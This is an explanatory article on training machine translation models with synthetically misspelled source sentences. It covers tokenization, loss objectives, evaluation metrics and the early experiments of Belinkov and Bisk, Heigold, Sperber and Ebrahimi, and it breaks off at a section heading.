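# Black-box adversarial training for machine translation: training on synthetically corrupted source sentences

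## Noisy input and the idea of training on it

Black-box adversarial training prepares a machine translation model for misspelled input. A developer uses a simple program to add errors to the source sentences (the ones to be translated) in the training data, leaves the correct translations unchanged, and trains the model on the resulting pairs. The method is called "black-box" because the program needs no access to the model. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) brought the name into translation research. The method is also called "noise training".

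In this field, noise means typos, misspellings and similar damage to text. Researchers call it synthetic if a rule or program produced it and natural if people did. Natural noise usually includes human errors that researchers collect from one source, such as Wikipedia's edit history, and insert into other text. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, call these inserted errors hybrid and use "natural" only for errors in their original setting. Text without added errors is called clean.

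*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) describes a 2017 case in which Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and the police arrested an innocent man. The system had confused the word with another that differs from it by one character.

### How a translation model reads a sentence

In neural machine translation (NMT) a neural network learns to translate from a parallel corpus, a large collection of source sentences, each with its translation, the target sentence. One half of the usual network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into lists of numbers. The other half, the decoder, produces the translation one unit at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every unit in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the human translation. For a source sentence $x$ and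 a target sentence $y$ with units $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network gives to the correct next unit, given the source sentence and the correct units before it. The loss is small when these probabilities are high. After each batch of sentence pairs, an optimiser changes $\theta$ slightly to lower the loss. Nothing in this procedure rewards good translations of source sentences unlike those in the corpus.

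How much a typo disturbs a translation model depends on the units the model uses. Early systems had vocabularies of only about 30,000 to 50,000 whole words, so a misspelled word was usually missing from the vocabulary. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, replaced whole words with subwords, which they selected using a compression algorithm called byte pair encoding. The algorithm starts from single characters plus an end-of-word mark. It counts all adjacent pairs in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. To split a new word, it applies the same joins in the same order. Common words end up whole, and rare ones are split into pieces that appear elsewhere in the training text.

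"Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" gives a toy example that can show how a typo changes the pieces a model receives. From the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", byte-pair encoding learns four joins: r with the end mark, l with o, lo with w, and e with the final r. It then splits the unseen word "lower" into two sensible pieces, "low" and "er". If a typist swaps two letters and writes "lwoer", the l and the o are no longer adjacent, so the second and third joins can't apply. The model then receives "l", "w", "o" and "er", without the piece "low" that carried the meaning.

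Real vocabularies behave the same way. *From Tokens to Words*, a 2024 study of how language models put words together, gives the example of "development", which is normally a single unit. Swapping two letters gives "develpoment", which breaks into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". Adding an f gives "develfopment", which breaks into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment", and the network then looks up a vector for "elf" that it learned from other words.

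*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared clean and noisy text under five tokenizers (the programs that cut text into units) by counting the unit insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the two versions, relative to the length of the clean one. At the same noise setting, edits to characters gave distances of 0.66 to 0.86, while edits to whole words gave only 0.09 to 0.11. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that the tokenizer of a conventional English–French model cut clean English into an average of 1.25 pieces per word, and English with keyboard typos into 2.71. Some very common typos are exceptions. A tokenizer built on web text may well have "teh" as a single unit, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite*, but one built on carefully edited text probably will not.

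A model can also read single characters or bytes. A typo then alters only a small part of the sequence, but sequences are much longer and translation is slower. Typos can still cause errors, because the network learns to combine letters into something meaningful from correctly spelled words. A character CNN, for instance, builds the representation of a word from short runs of its letters. If the runs are three letters long, "noise" contains "noi", "ois" and "ise", while "nosie" contains "nos", "osi" and "sie", so the two words have no run in common. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, describe both subword and character encoders as highly sensitive to spelling mistakes.

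### Two training objectives

The idea of training on damaged input owes much to computer vision. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would hardly notice the change. Adversarial training puts such inputs, together with the right answers, into the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out what the procedure ought to minimise. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on clean pairs:

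$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \; L(\theta, x, y)$$

The symbol $D$ stands for the distribution from which sentence pairs come, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over it. Carried over to translation, the white-box objective of Mądry and colleagues and the black-box objective of noise training are

$$\text{white-box:} \quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

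$$\text{black-box:} \quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q(\cdot \mid x)} \; L(\theta, x', y)$$

In both lines, $x'$ is a corrupted version of the source sentence $x$, and the target sentence $y$ is unchanged. $S(x)$ is the set of corruptions that the developer allows, for example every sentence that differs from $x$ by at most one letter per word. The maximum selects the corruption in that set on which the current model does worst. In the black-box line, $q(\cdot \mid x)$ is a fixed probability distribution over corrupted versions of $x$. In practice it is a procedure such as "choose one word in ten and swap two neighbouring letters in it". The procedure may leave some sentences unchanged, which keeps clean text in the training data.

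The worst corruption in $S(x)$ depends on $\theta$, so it changes as the model learns, and the developer has to search for it repeatedly, using the model's gradients. This search takes a lot of computation because the possible edits to a sentence multiply quickly. The recipe $q$ does not depend on $\theta$, so a developer can write out the whole corrupted corpus before training begins, or draw fresh errors on each pass without using the model.

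As long as $q$ produces only members of $S(x)$, the average loss cannot exceed the maximum, so good performance in the worst case guarantees good performance on average. The reverse does not hold. Suppose a sentence has ten equally likely corruptions, nine with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 11. The average is 2 and the worst case is 11. The corruption with a loss of 11 matters more with a hostile writer, who will look for it, than with a careless one, who will seldom produce it.

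### One sentence pair

A short German sentence shows what the method does to the data.

| | Source sentence | Target sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Die Nacht war kalt. | The night was cold. |
| Pair for noise training | Die Nahct war kslt. | The night was cold. |

The program has swapped two letters in "Nacht" and replaced the a in "kalt" with the letter on a neighbouring key. Two of the four words contain an error, so the noise rate is 50%. The loss is still the sum over "The", "night", "was" and "cold", so training pushes the encoder to represent "Nahct" so that the decoder can recover "night". The target side contains no errors, so the decoder is not trained to produce them.

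The original translation remains correct only if the corrupted word has no other meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of changing the German word "nacht" ("night") to "nackt" ("naked"). A model that translates "nackt" as "nude" is correct, so they allowed an edit only if the result was not already a word in the vocabulary. Without this check, a program that corrupts words at random will occasionally produce a correctly spelled word and pair it with the wrong translation.

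### What "black-box" and "adversarial" mean here

In computer security, "black-box" has a wider sense. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a black-box attacker as one who has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to send it inputs and receive its predictions. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker sends artificial inputs to the target model, trains a substitute model on the resulting predictions, and then designs adversarial examples against the substitute, expecting them to fool the target too.

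Ebrahimi and colleagues also define a black-box attacker as someone who can query the model, yet they classify random keyboard typos as black-box too. The program that makes these typos uses neither the model's parameters nor its output. Basic noise training never queries the model, and it would corrupt a corpus in the same way for any other model.

"Adversarial" is also a loose name, since the method has no adversary. It is close to data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of examples to a training set, which Sperduti and Moreo list among the main remedies for misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk connect it with work from the 1990s that added noise to a network's inputs as regularisation, a way to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Anyone who takes "adversarial" literally may expect protection against attackers, but the method trains for average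 performance over random typos, which does not guarantee that protection.

### Scoring translations of clean and noisy text

Most of the experiments on noise training report BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a model's translations and human reference translations:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the model's output that also occur in the reference, with a limit on how often a repeated sequence may count. The factor $B$ lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference and equals 1 otherwise. The counts cover the whole test set. BLEU takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't measure meaning. If the reference is "The night was cold", then "The night was chilly" and "The night was loud" receive the same score.

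*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a learned alternative to BLEU. A pretrained multilingual network converts the source sentence, the model's translation and the reference into vectors, and in the basic version a smaller network on top learns to predict the score that human judges gave. On English–German output from a 2019 evaluation campaign, agreement with human rankings was 0.248 for BLEU and 0.427 for the best of the three COMET models, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 is full agreement.

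COMET also has weaknesses. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored one online system's English–German translations at 0.837 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a file of empty lines got 0.335. An outdated version of the software gave the same translations 0.796, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues recommend an overlap score such as BLEU as a check. Noisy input adds another problem because COMET also takes the source sentence as input, so typos in it can affect the score directly. To prevent this, Peters and Martins gave COMET the clean source even when the translation model had worked from the corrupted one.

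A score on a single test set, whether clean or noisy, is a poor measure of robustness. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) compared English–German models that differed in how they split words into subwords. On clean text, standard byte pair encoding reached 39.70 BLEU and a variant that randomly skips some merges during training reached 39.65, a difference far inside the margin of error. On misspelled text, the first fell to 29.38 and the second only to 33.13, a gap that the clean scores alone would have hidden. The noisy score as a percentage of the clean score (74% and 84% here) can also mislead, because a model that scores 10 on both clean and noisy text would get 100% despite translating poorly. A noise-training experiment therefore needs clean and noisy scores for both the ordinary model and the model trained on errors.

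### Errors on purpose and dirt by accident

In a separate line of research, "noisy training data" means parallel corpora that accidentally contain bad sentence pairs, usually because software gathered them from the web. Researchers have found that this noise does great harm. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, inspected 200 German–English pairs from one such corpus and judged 23% of them acceptable. In 41% the two sentences were not translations of each other, and another 4% had been left untranslated. When they added an equal amount of this material to a clean corpus, the BLEU score of their neural system fell from 27.2 to 17.3.

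They then added each kind of noise separately. Untranslated pairs, with the German source copied into the target side, did by far the most damage. Adding an amount equal to 5% of the clean corpus cut the score to 17.6, and adding as much as the whole clean corpus cut it to 3.2. At 20%, the system returned 60% of the test sentences unchanged because it had learned to copy. Misaligned sentences did much less damage, lowering the score by 1.9 points at the highest amount. They misaligned sentences by shuffling one side of the corpus at random, whereas *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (2024) builds harder cases by choosing wrong targets that resemble the right one in wording and length.

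Noise training differs in that it corrupts only the source sentence and keeps the correct translation as the target. An untranslated or misaligned pair teaches the model a wrong translation, so such pairs are usually filtered out. Of the conditions that Khayrallah and Koehn tried, the closest to noise training put the source words in random order and left the translation intact. This lowered the score by 0.3 points with the least noise and 1.7 with the most. Peters and Martins cite the paper as a warning that training on noise can lower quality on clean text. It is indirect evidence at best about typos, since none of its conditions involved misspelled words, and Khayrallah and Koehn distinguish their subject from that of Belinkov and Bisk.

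## 2017 and early 2018: the first experiments

Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) were among the first to train a translation model on misspelled source sentences, in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*. They began with Google Translate, which in February 2017 gave a perfect German version of a long English sentence about a restaurant bill. They then swapped a few neighbouring letters in the English, so that "on" became "no" and "menu" became "mneu", errors that a human reader can understand with little effort. The new German version contained "nicht" ("not") twice and an invented noun, "Mneu".

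### Scrambled words and random letters

Heigold and colleagues damaged words with swaps, flips and scrambles. To make swaps, their program goes through a word from left to right and exchanges neighbouring letters with a fixed probability at each position, so a letter can move several places. A flip replaces a letter with a random character, which may be a digit or a punctuation mark ("card" becomes "car¿"). A scramble randomly reorders all the letters of a word except the first and last.

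These operations differ in how many forms they can give a word. With an alphabet of $C$ characters, a single flip can turn a word of $n$ letters into up to $nC$ forms. A scramble can produce up to $(n-2)!$ forms, which is 720 for "purchase". No corpus contains all of these forms for every word, so a model has to learn something more general than a list of misspellings.

Heigold and colleagues first trained a German–English model on clean text. They then fine-tuned it, which means that they continued training the finished model on other data. In the fine-tuning data, half of the sentences were clean, a fifth had swaps with a probability of 5% per position, a fifth had flips with a probability of 5% per letter, and in a tenth every word was scrambled. For words of six letters, a 5% flip rate comes to about three typos in ten words. They did this with a model that read the source sentence in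 subwords and with one that read each word letter by letter, and tested both on news text. The scores are in BLEU:

| Test text | Subwords, clean training | Subwords, noise training | Letters, clean training | Letters, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.6 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Swaps (5%) | 19.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| Flips (5%) | 16.1 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| All words scrambled | 3.6 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 20.0 |
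| Same mixture as in training | 21.9 | 25.6 | 21.1 | 28.5 |

The letter-based model gained 7.4 points on the mixture and lost almost nothing on clean text, while the subword model gained 3.7 and lost 1.2. The two models differed most on scrambled words, probably because scrambling keeps all of a word's letters but few of its original subwords.

Heigold and colleagues also tried the method on morphological tagging, which labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical features. Accuracy on English fell from about 95% on clean text to about 80% on noisy text, and noise training brought it back above 90%. The kind of error in the training data mattered more than the amount. A tagger trained on swaps improved by about ten points on scrambled words but became slightly worse on flips. German taggers trained with flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30% performed about equally well. Heigold and colleagues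 warned that their errors were idealised and that they had not tested the models on text from real users.

### Errors like those of a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser replaces, adds or drops whole words. Sperber, Niehues and Waibel (2017), in *Toward Robust Neural Machine Translation for Noisy Input Sequences*, tried to prepare a translation model for such errors. For a sentence of $n$ words, their program draws the number of edits $k$ from a Poisson distribution cut off at $n$:

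$$P(k) \propto \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}, \qquad \lambda = \tau n, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, n$$

The setting $\tau$ controls the noise rate. At $\tau = 0.1$, a sentence of twenty words receives about two edits on average. The program divides the edits at random among substitutions, insertions and deletions, and draws any new words from the vocabulary. These edits can destroy information that a typo would usually preserve. If the program deletes "no" ("not") from a Spanish sentence, the target sentence still contains the negation, so the model has to learn to produce a word without evidence for it.

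Sperber and colleagues worked with Spanish telephone conversations and their English translations. The speech recogniser had a word error rate of 41.3% on the test calls. Fine-tuning on the artificial errors improved translation by less than 1.5 BLEU points, and only at small to moderate values of $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.4$, close to the real noise rate, the results were poor. Fine-tuning on the recogniser's actual transcripts did worse still, scoring 32.55 BLEU, compared with above 35 for the model without noise training.

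One possible reason is that when the source sentence is very unreliable, the decoder learns to predict the next word from the words it has already produced. Sperber and colleagues also suspected overfitting, because the transcripts contained the same errors on every pass through the data. They tried to make the artificial errors more realistic by choosing replacements with similar spellings, corrupting short words more often, and matching the recogniser's proportions of substitutions, insertions and deletions. None of these changes helped noticeably.

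Their results also show how BLEU can mislead. A model trained with only word deletions scored about as well as one trained with the full mixture, but clearly worse when BLEU was computed without its penalty for short output. The model trained on clean text tended to translate noisy input too briefly. Training on shortened source sentences counteracted this, which raised BLEU without making the words more accurate.

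### Human errors in TED talks

Neither of these experiments included mistakes that people make in writing. Belinkov and Bisk, who published the first version of their paper in November 2017, collected such mistakes and compared them with synthetic noise. They used TED talk transcripts with English translations: about 235,000 sentence pairs from French, 210,000 from German and 122,000 from Czech. The test sets had between 800 and 1,400 sentences.

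They tested three kinds of model. The first, called "Nematus" here, was a strong subword system built with the toolkit of that name. The second, "char2char", reads and writes single characters. For both, they used finished models that other researchers had trained. The third was a character CNN with 1,000 filters, each spanning six letters, which they trained themselves on the TED data. They trained only this CNN and a simpler letter-averaging model on noise, so their results don't show whether noise training helps subword systems.

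Four rules produced the synthetic noise:

| Name | Rule | "noise" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchange two neighbouring letters, leaving the first and last in place | nosie |
| Mid | Shuffle all letters except the first and last | nisoe |
| Rand | Shuffle all letters | iones |
| Key | Replace one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard | noide |

The program applied the chosen rule to every word it could. Swap and Mid need at least four letters, so shorter words stayed intact.

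They had no parallel corpus with human spelling errors, so they built a look-up table for each language that matched words with misspellings people had made. The French errors came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, and most involved wrong accents, words that sound alike, or wrong verb forms. For German they combined Wikipedia revisions with texts by language learners, and for Czech they used essays by non-native speakers. They then replaced every word in the corpus that had an entry in the table, choosing at random with equal probability if it had several misspellings.

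The French table covered 65,156 words, the Czech one 6,036 and the German one 1,344, each with an average of 2.5 to 2.7 misspellings per word. Because many of the listed words are common, even the German table was enough to corrupt 40% of the words in the test set, though only 25% of those longer than four letters.

### The damage to models trained on clean text

Access to letters gave these systems little protection against noise. The character CNN scored 34.79 BLEU on clean German text, but only 14.02 with natural noise, 9.25 with Swap, 6.40 with Key and 1.02 with Rand. Nematus dropped from 34.22 to 10.68 with natural noise and 0.61 with Key. Char2char dropped from 29.97 to 12.68 with natural noise and 2.96 with Key.

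Natural noise looks much milder than synthetic noise in these scores mostly because it affected fewer words. At full strength, the natural errors changed 37.8% of the German tokens (words and punctuation marks), Swap changed 51.1% and Rand 76.7%. Belinkov and Bisk also tested lower rates. Nematus scored 8.49 with 38% of the tokens scrambled by Rand and 9.49 with 35.8% changed by Swap, only slightly below its 10.68 on natural noise. A misspelled word apparently harmed its translations nearly as much as a word with its letters in random order.

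They also gave the systems a German version of a well-known internet joke, a paragraph with scrambled words about people's ability to read scrambled words. A native speaker who did not know the joke translated it easily. Char2char produced a sentence about Cambridge being "one of the most important features" of Cambridge, and Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its output.

An obvious remedy is to correct the spelling first. Belinkov and Bisk ran the texts with natural errors through Google's spell-checker, accepted the first suggestion for every mistake it found, and gave the result to Google Translate:

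| Source language | Clean | Natural noise | Natural noise after spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The spell-checker recovered about a third of the lost points in German and less than a fifth in French, but made the Czech translations slightly worse. Czech words have many inflected forms, and the checker often suggested a long list of them, so its first suggestion was frequently wrong. A person choosing from the list would presumably have done better, so the result applies to fully automatic correction with the tools of early 2018.

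### Training on noisy copies

For noise training, Belinkov and Bisk replaced the whole training set with a noisy copy of the same size. They made one fixed copy for each kind of noise, so the network met the same errors on every pass. For mixtures, the program drew one kind of noise at random for each sentence. Unlike Heigold and colleagues, they set aside no share of clean sentences. These are the BLEU scores of the German character CNN after each kind of training:

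| Training text | Clean | Swap | Mid | Rand | Key | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swap | 32.66 | 34.76 | 29.03 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Mid | 34.32 | 34.26 | 34.27 | 3.50 | 5.08 | 14.43 |
| Rand | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.75 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Key | 32.87 | 10.13 | 8.39 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural | 25.79 | 8.20 | 5.73 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
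| Rand + Key | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.32 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| Rand + Natural | 32.37 | 32.40 | 31.91 | 32.11 | 4.77 | 33.00 |
| Key + Natural | 30.39 | 13.51 | 8.99 | 1.53 | 32.23 | 33.46 |
| Rand + Key + Natural | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.54 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Each model translated text containing the noise it had trained on almost as well as the ordinary model translated clean text. Models rarely improved on kinds of noise absent from their training data. Training on Key left the score on Rand at 1.16, and training on Rand lowered the score on Key from 6.40 to 3.00.

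Transfer did occur among the three kinds of shuffling, but only from the more severe to the milder. The Rand model scored above 33 on Swap and Mid, while the Swap model reached only 2.19 on Rand. The difference is probably due to the number of possible forms. A word of eight different letters has 5 possible Swap forms, 720 Mid forms and 40,320 Rand forms, and a four-letter word such as "kalt" ("cold") has a single Swap form, "klat". A model trained on Swap can do well by learning a few fixed misspellings per word, and the Swap model scored two points higher on Swap text than on correctly spelled text. Rand produces too many forms to learn one by one, so the network has to rely on which letters are present and ignore their order.

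Training on synthetic noise did little to prepare the model for human errors. The best synthetic mixture, Rand + Key, scored 15.59 on natural noise, 1.57 points more than the model trained on clean text. Adding natural errors to the mixture raised the score to 31.60. The model trained on all three kinds of noise was not the best on any single test, but it had the highest average, 30.70, and scored 31.29 on clean text. Its translation of the scrambled joke was partly correct, beginning "According to a study of Cambridge University, it doesn't matter which technology", where "technology" should be "order".

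Training on natural noise alone lowered scores on clean text by 9 points for the German model, 13.8 for the French and 8 for the Czech. A likely reason is that the program replaced every word that had an entry in the table, so the network almost never saw those words spelled correctly. In German, they made up 37% of the training text. Mixing in other noise recovered much of the loss, and training on Rand + Natural brought the German model back up to 32.37.

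The French and Czech results follow the same pattern, with larger losses on clean text. Training on Rand, Key and natural noise lowered scores on clean text from 42.54 to 36.97 in French and from 25.99 to 21.30 in Czech. It raised scores on natural noise from 17.42 to 31.77 in French and from 10.20 to 18.38 in Czech.

### Averaging the letters

Belinkov and Bisk also tried to build tolerance into the network itself. In a letter-averaging model, which they called "meanChar", the representation of a word is the mean of the vectors of its letters. For a word $w$ with letters $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and letter vectors $e(c_i)$,

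$$v(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e(c_i)$$

Letter order doesn't affect the mean, so "noise", "nosie" and "iones" have the same representation. The model's scores on clean and scrambled text are therefore equal by definition, even without training on noise. But correct words made of the same letters, such as German "ein" ("a") and "nie" ("never"), also share a representation, so the model has to distinguish them using the rest of the sentence.

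Trained on clean text, the letter-averaging model scored 34.26 in French and 27.53 in German. These scores are 7 to 8 points below the character CNN's on clean text, but far above its scores on scrambled text. In Czech the model reached only 3.73, perhaps because Czech expresses so much grammar through word endings. It also handled errors that change the letters themselves poorly, scoring 3.34 on Key noise and 9.41 on natural noise in German.

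Noise training helped this model inconsistently. Training on Key raised its Key score from 4.27 to 29.75 in French, but only from 3.34 to 8.84 in German. Adding Rand to the Key training then raised the German Key score to 22.41 but cut the French one to 11.09. A Rand sentence is identical to a clean one for a model that averages letters, so it is hard to explain why adding Rand helped in German and did so much damage in French. Some of these runs may simply have failed to train properly. Belinkov and Bisk give a single score for each condition, with no measure of variation between runs, so we can't tell from the table whether averaging or unstable training was at fault.

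### How one network copes with several kinds of noise

The character CNN can learn to imitate letter averaging if training leads it there. Each of its filters covers six letters at a time. The network represents every letter by 25 numbers, and a filter has six weights for each of these numbers, one per position. If the six weights are equal, the filter adds up the letters in its window regardless of their order, while unequal weights make it respond to particular sequences.

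Belinkov and Bisk suspected that different filters learn to deal with different kinds of noise. To examine this they calculated how much the six weights vary, and averaged the result over all 1,000 filters. For each of the 25 numbers $d$, with $w_{f,k,d}$ as the weight of filter $f$ at position $k$, this gives

$$\bar{s}_d = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{f=1}^{1000} \text{Var}(w_{f,1,d}, \dots, w_{f,6,d})$$

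The model trained on Rand had by far the lowest values, and they were nearly the same for all 25 numbers. Random shuffling leaves no useful letter sequences to detect, so the network became close to a letter-averaging model. Training on Key or natural noise gave high values, and training on all three kinds gave values in between.

That result fits their explanation but does not establish it. An intermediate average could arise if some filters add up letters and others detect sequences, or if all 1,000 filters do a little of both. Distinguishing the two cases would require looking at the spread across filters, which the averaging removes.

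### What kinds of errors people had made

Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand to find out why synthetic noise had prepared the model so badly for human errors. They attributed 34% to sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" ("nevertheless") and "Tud" for "Tut" ("does"). Another 32% were missing letters, such as "sebst" for "selbst" ("self"). The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and added letters. None of the four synthetic rules removes a letter or takes account of pronunciation. The sample is so small that each percentage could easily be off by 15 points, and many of the German errors came from language learners, who may well misspell by ear more often than native speakers.

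Ebrahimi and colleagues later sorted the same errors by the edit that would produce them. One kind of simple edit (replacing, inserting, deleting or swapping letters) was enough to produce 80% of the German errors, 70% of the French and 64% of the Czech. The two counts are compatible, since "Tud" is an error of sound and also a one-letter replacement. A single swap was the rarest of these edits in all three languages, so Swap, the most natural-looking of the synthetic rules, imitates an error that people in these collections seldom made. The synthetic rules also left out deletions and insertions. Karpukhin and colleagues showed in 2019 that this omission mattered, when training on random errors that included both transferred to human typos.

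Some of the human errors are real words with another meaning, such as "zieht" ("pulls") for "sieht" ("sees"). Belinkov and Bisk left these errors in the training data.

### The same misspellings in training and testing

The jump from 15.59 to 31.60 on natural noise is the most striking result for German, but it needs qualifying because the program took the training and test errors from the same table. The German table has 1,344 words with 2.5 misspellings each, or about 3,400 misspellings, and the program used them for some 1.5 million replacements in the training text. A network trained on natural noise alone was therefore trained on each misspelling more than 400 times on average. It could learn "sebst" as another German word for "self" without learning anything about missing letters.

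Belinkov and Bisk knew of the overlap and checked what share of the words in the test text had never occurred in training. Synthetic noise raised that share, so the models trained on it had to handle new misspellings. With natural noise the share was about the same as for clean text. They offered the check as reassurance that the overlap had not made the test text more familiar than usual. It also means that the misspelled words were about as likely to have appeared in the natural-noise model's training data as ordinary words are to appear in an ordinary model's.

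The scores on other noise also point to memorisation. A model that had learned to tolerate human typos in general should do somewhat better on Key, where a single letter is wrong. The German model trained on natural noise scored 4.80 there, below the 6.40 of the model trained on clean text, although part of the drop may be because it translates correctly spelled words less well. The other languages offer some support. In French, where the table is much larger, each misspelling occurred only about 12 times on average, and training on natural noise brought the score on natural noise to 85% of the ordinary model's clean score, compared with 99% in German. But the Czech model reached only 83% with about 60 repetitions, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation. Belinkov and Bisk do not report a test on misspellings held back from training, which would have answered the question. Ebrahimi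 and colleagues repeated the German experiment with the released scripts, and training on natural noise raised their score from 17.24 to 32.14. Their result confirms the size of the effect, but they also used the same table for training and testing.

The noise rate is also a problem, since few writers misspell two words in five. At the lowest rate Belinkov and Bisk tried, 3.7% of the tokens contained a natural error, and Nematus, trained on clean text, still scored 31.27. The character CNN trained on all three kinds of noise scored 31.29 on error-free text. At a 3.7% error rate, this kind of noise training might therefore not improve translation. The comparison is rough, because the two networks differ and the noise-trained model was never tested at low rates.

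Karpukhin and colleagues used natural errors only for testing. They argued that collecting such errors for every source language takes a lot of work, and that spelling mistakes vary so much between groups of writers and periods that a developer can hardly predict which ones will appear in a system's input.

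## 2018 to 2022: random errors compared with errors chosen against the model

The first experiments all drew their errors at random. In 2018 Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether training a model on the errors that most harm its translations makes it more robust. They kept most of Belinkov and Bisk's set-up: TED talks in French, German and Czech, a character CNN, and the scripts that produce Rand, Key and natural noise. They added a white-box program that uses the model's gradients to choose typos.

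### Ranking letter edits by gradient

The network receives each letter as a list of numbers, with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the letter itself is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing a letter $a$ with $b$ therefore lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry, so the replacement changes the loss by approximately

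$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

where $x_{ij}^{(b)}$ is the entry for character $b$ at letter $j$ of word $i$. Suppose that at the second letter of "kalt" the derivative is 0.9 for s and 0.2 for a. Writing "kslt" should then raise the loss by about 0.7.

One forward and one backward pass through the network give these derivatives for every character at every position. For a sentence of ten six-letter words and an alphabet of 100 characters, the program can use them to rank about 6,000 replacements. Trying each replacement would take about 6,000 passes. The program handles insertions, deletions and swaps in the same way, by treating each as a combination of several replacements.

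The estimate is rough because it assumes the loss changes linearly, and replacing a whole letter is a large step. On the German test set, the estimated and true increases in loss had a rank correlation of 0.61, which Ebrahimi and colleagues considered good enough for ranking edits. For training they used the fastest search, called "one-shot", which picks the best edit for each word separately and makes all the edits at once. Slower searches make one edit, recompute the gradients and repeat.

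### Damage to a model trained on clean text

Before training on these errors, Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much they harmed an ordinary model. They made one edit per word, either at random or by gradient, and obtained these BLEU scores:

| Edit | French, random | French, chosen | German, random | German, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter | 6.98 | 4.27 | 6.87 | 4.50 |
| Insert a letter | 4.85 | 4.74 | 4.31 | 3.91 |
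| Delete a letter | 5.86 | 4.99 | 5.73 | 5.63 |
| Swap two letters | 5.20 | 4.87 | 4.74 | 4.94 |

Random edits did almost as much damage as edits chosen against the model, and random swaps in German did slightly more. Chosen edits were clearly more damaging only for replacement, probably because it offers the most options. The scores were also so low with a typo in every word that choosing the typos better could hardly lower them further.

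Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that general damage to the translation is a poor test of an attack, because the system is so fragile. They proposed attacks with a specific goal, such as removing one word from the translation and leaving the rest intact. Gradients greatly reduced the number of characters a successful attack changed, from an average of 7.7 to 1.9 in a French sentence and from 6.5 to 1.9 in a German one. In another attack, replacing "Psychotherapeut" with "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed the English translation from "therapist" to "psychopath".

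In later experiments with larger models, it was also hard to do more damage than random letter errors did. Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked two pretrained systems, Marian and mBART. They used BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how much more an attack changed the translation than it changed the source sentence. The difference was 0.20 for random letter edits and 0.11 for subword replacements chosen using gradients. They attribute the result to the way letter edits break up subwords.

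That comparison changes two things at once, the kind of edit and the way of choosing it. Burnyshev and colleagues also tried letter swaps chosen by gradient, and these and random letter swaps were the two strongest attacks. The advantage of random edits nearly disappeared on scores that compare meaning. It was 0.06 on one of these scores, and there was none on another.

### Training on random and on chosen errors

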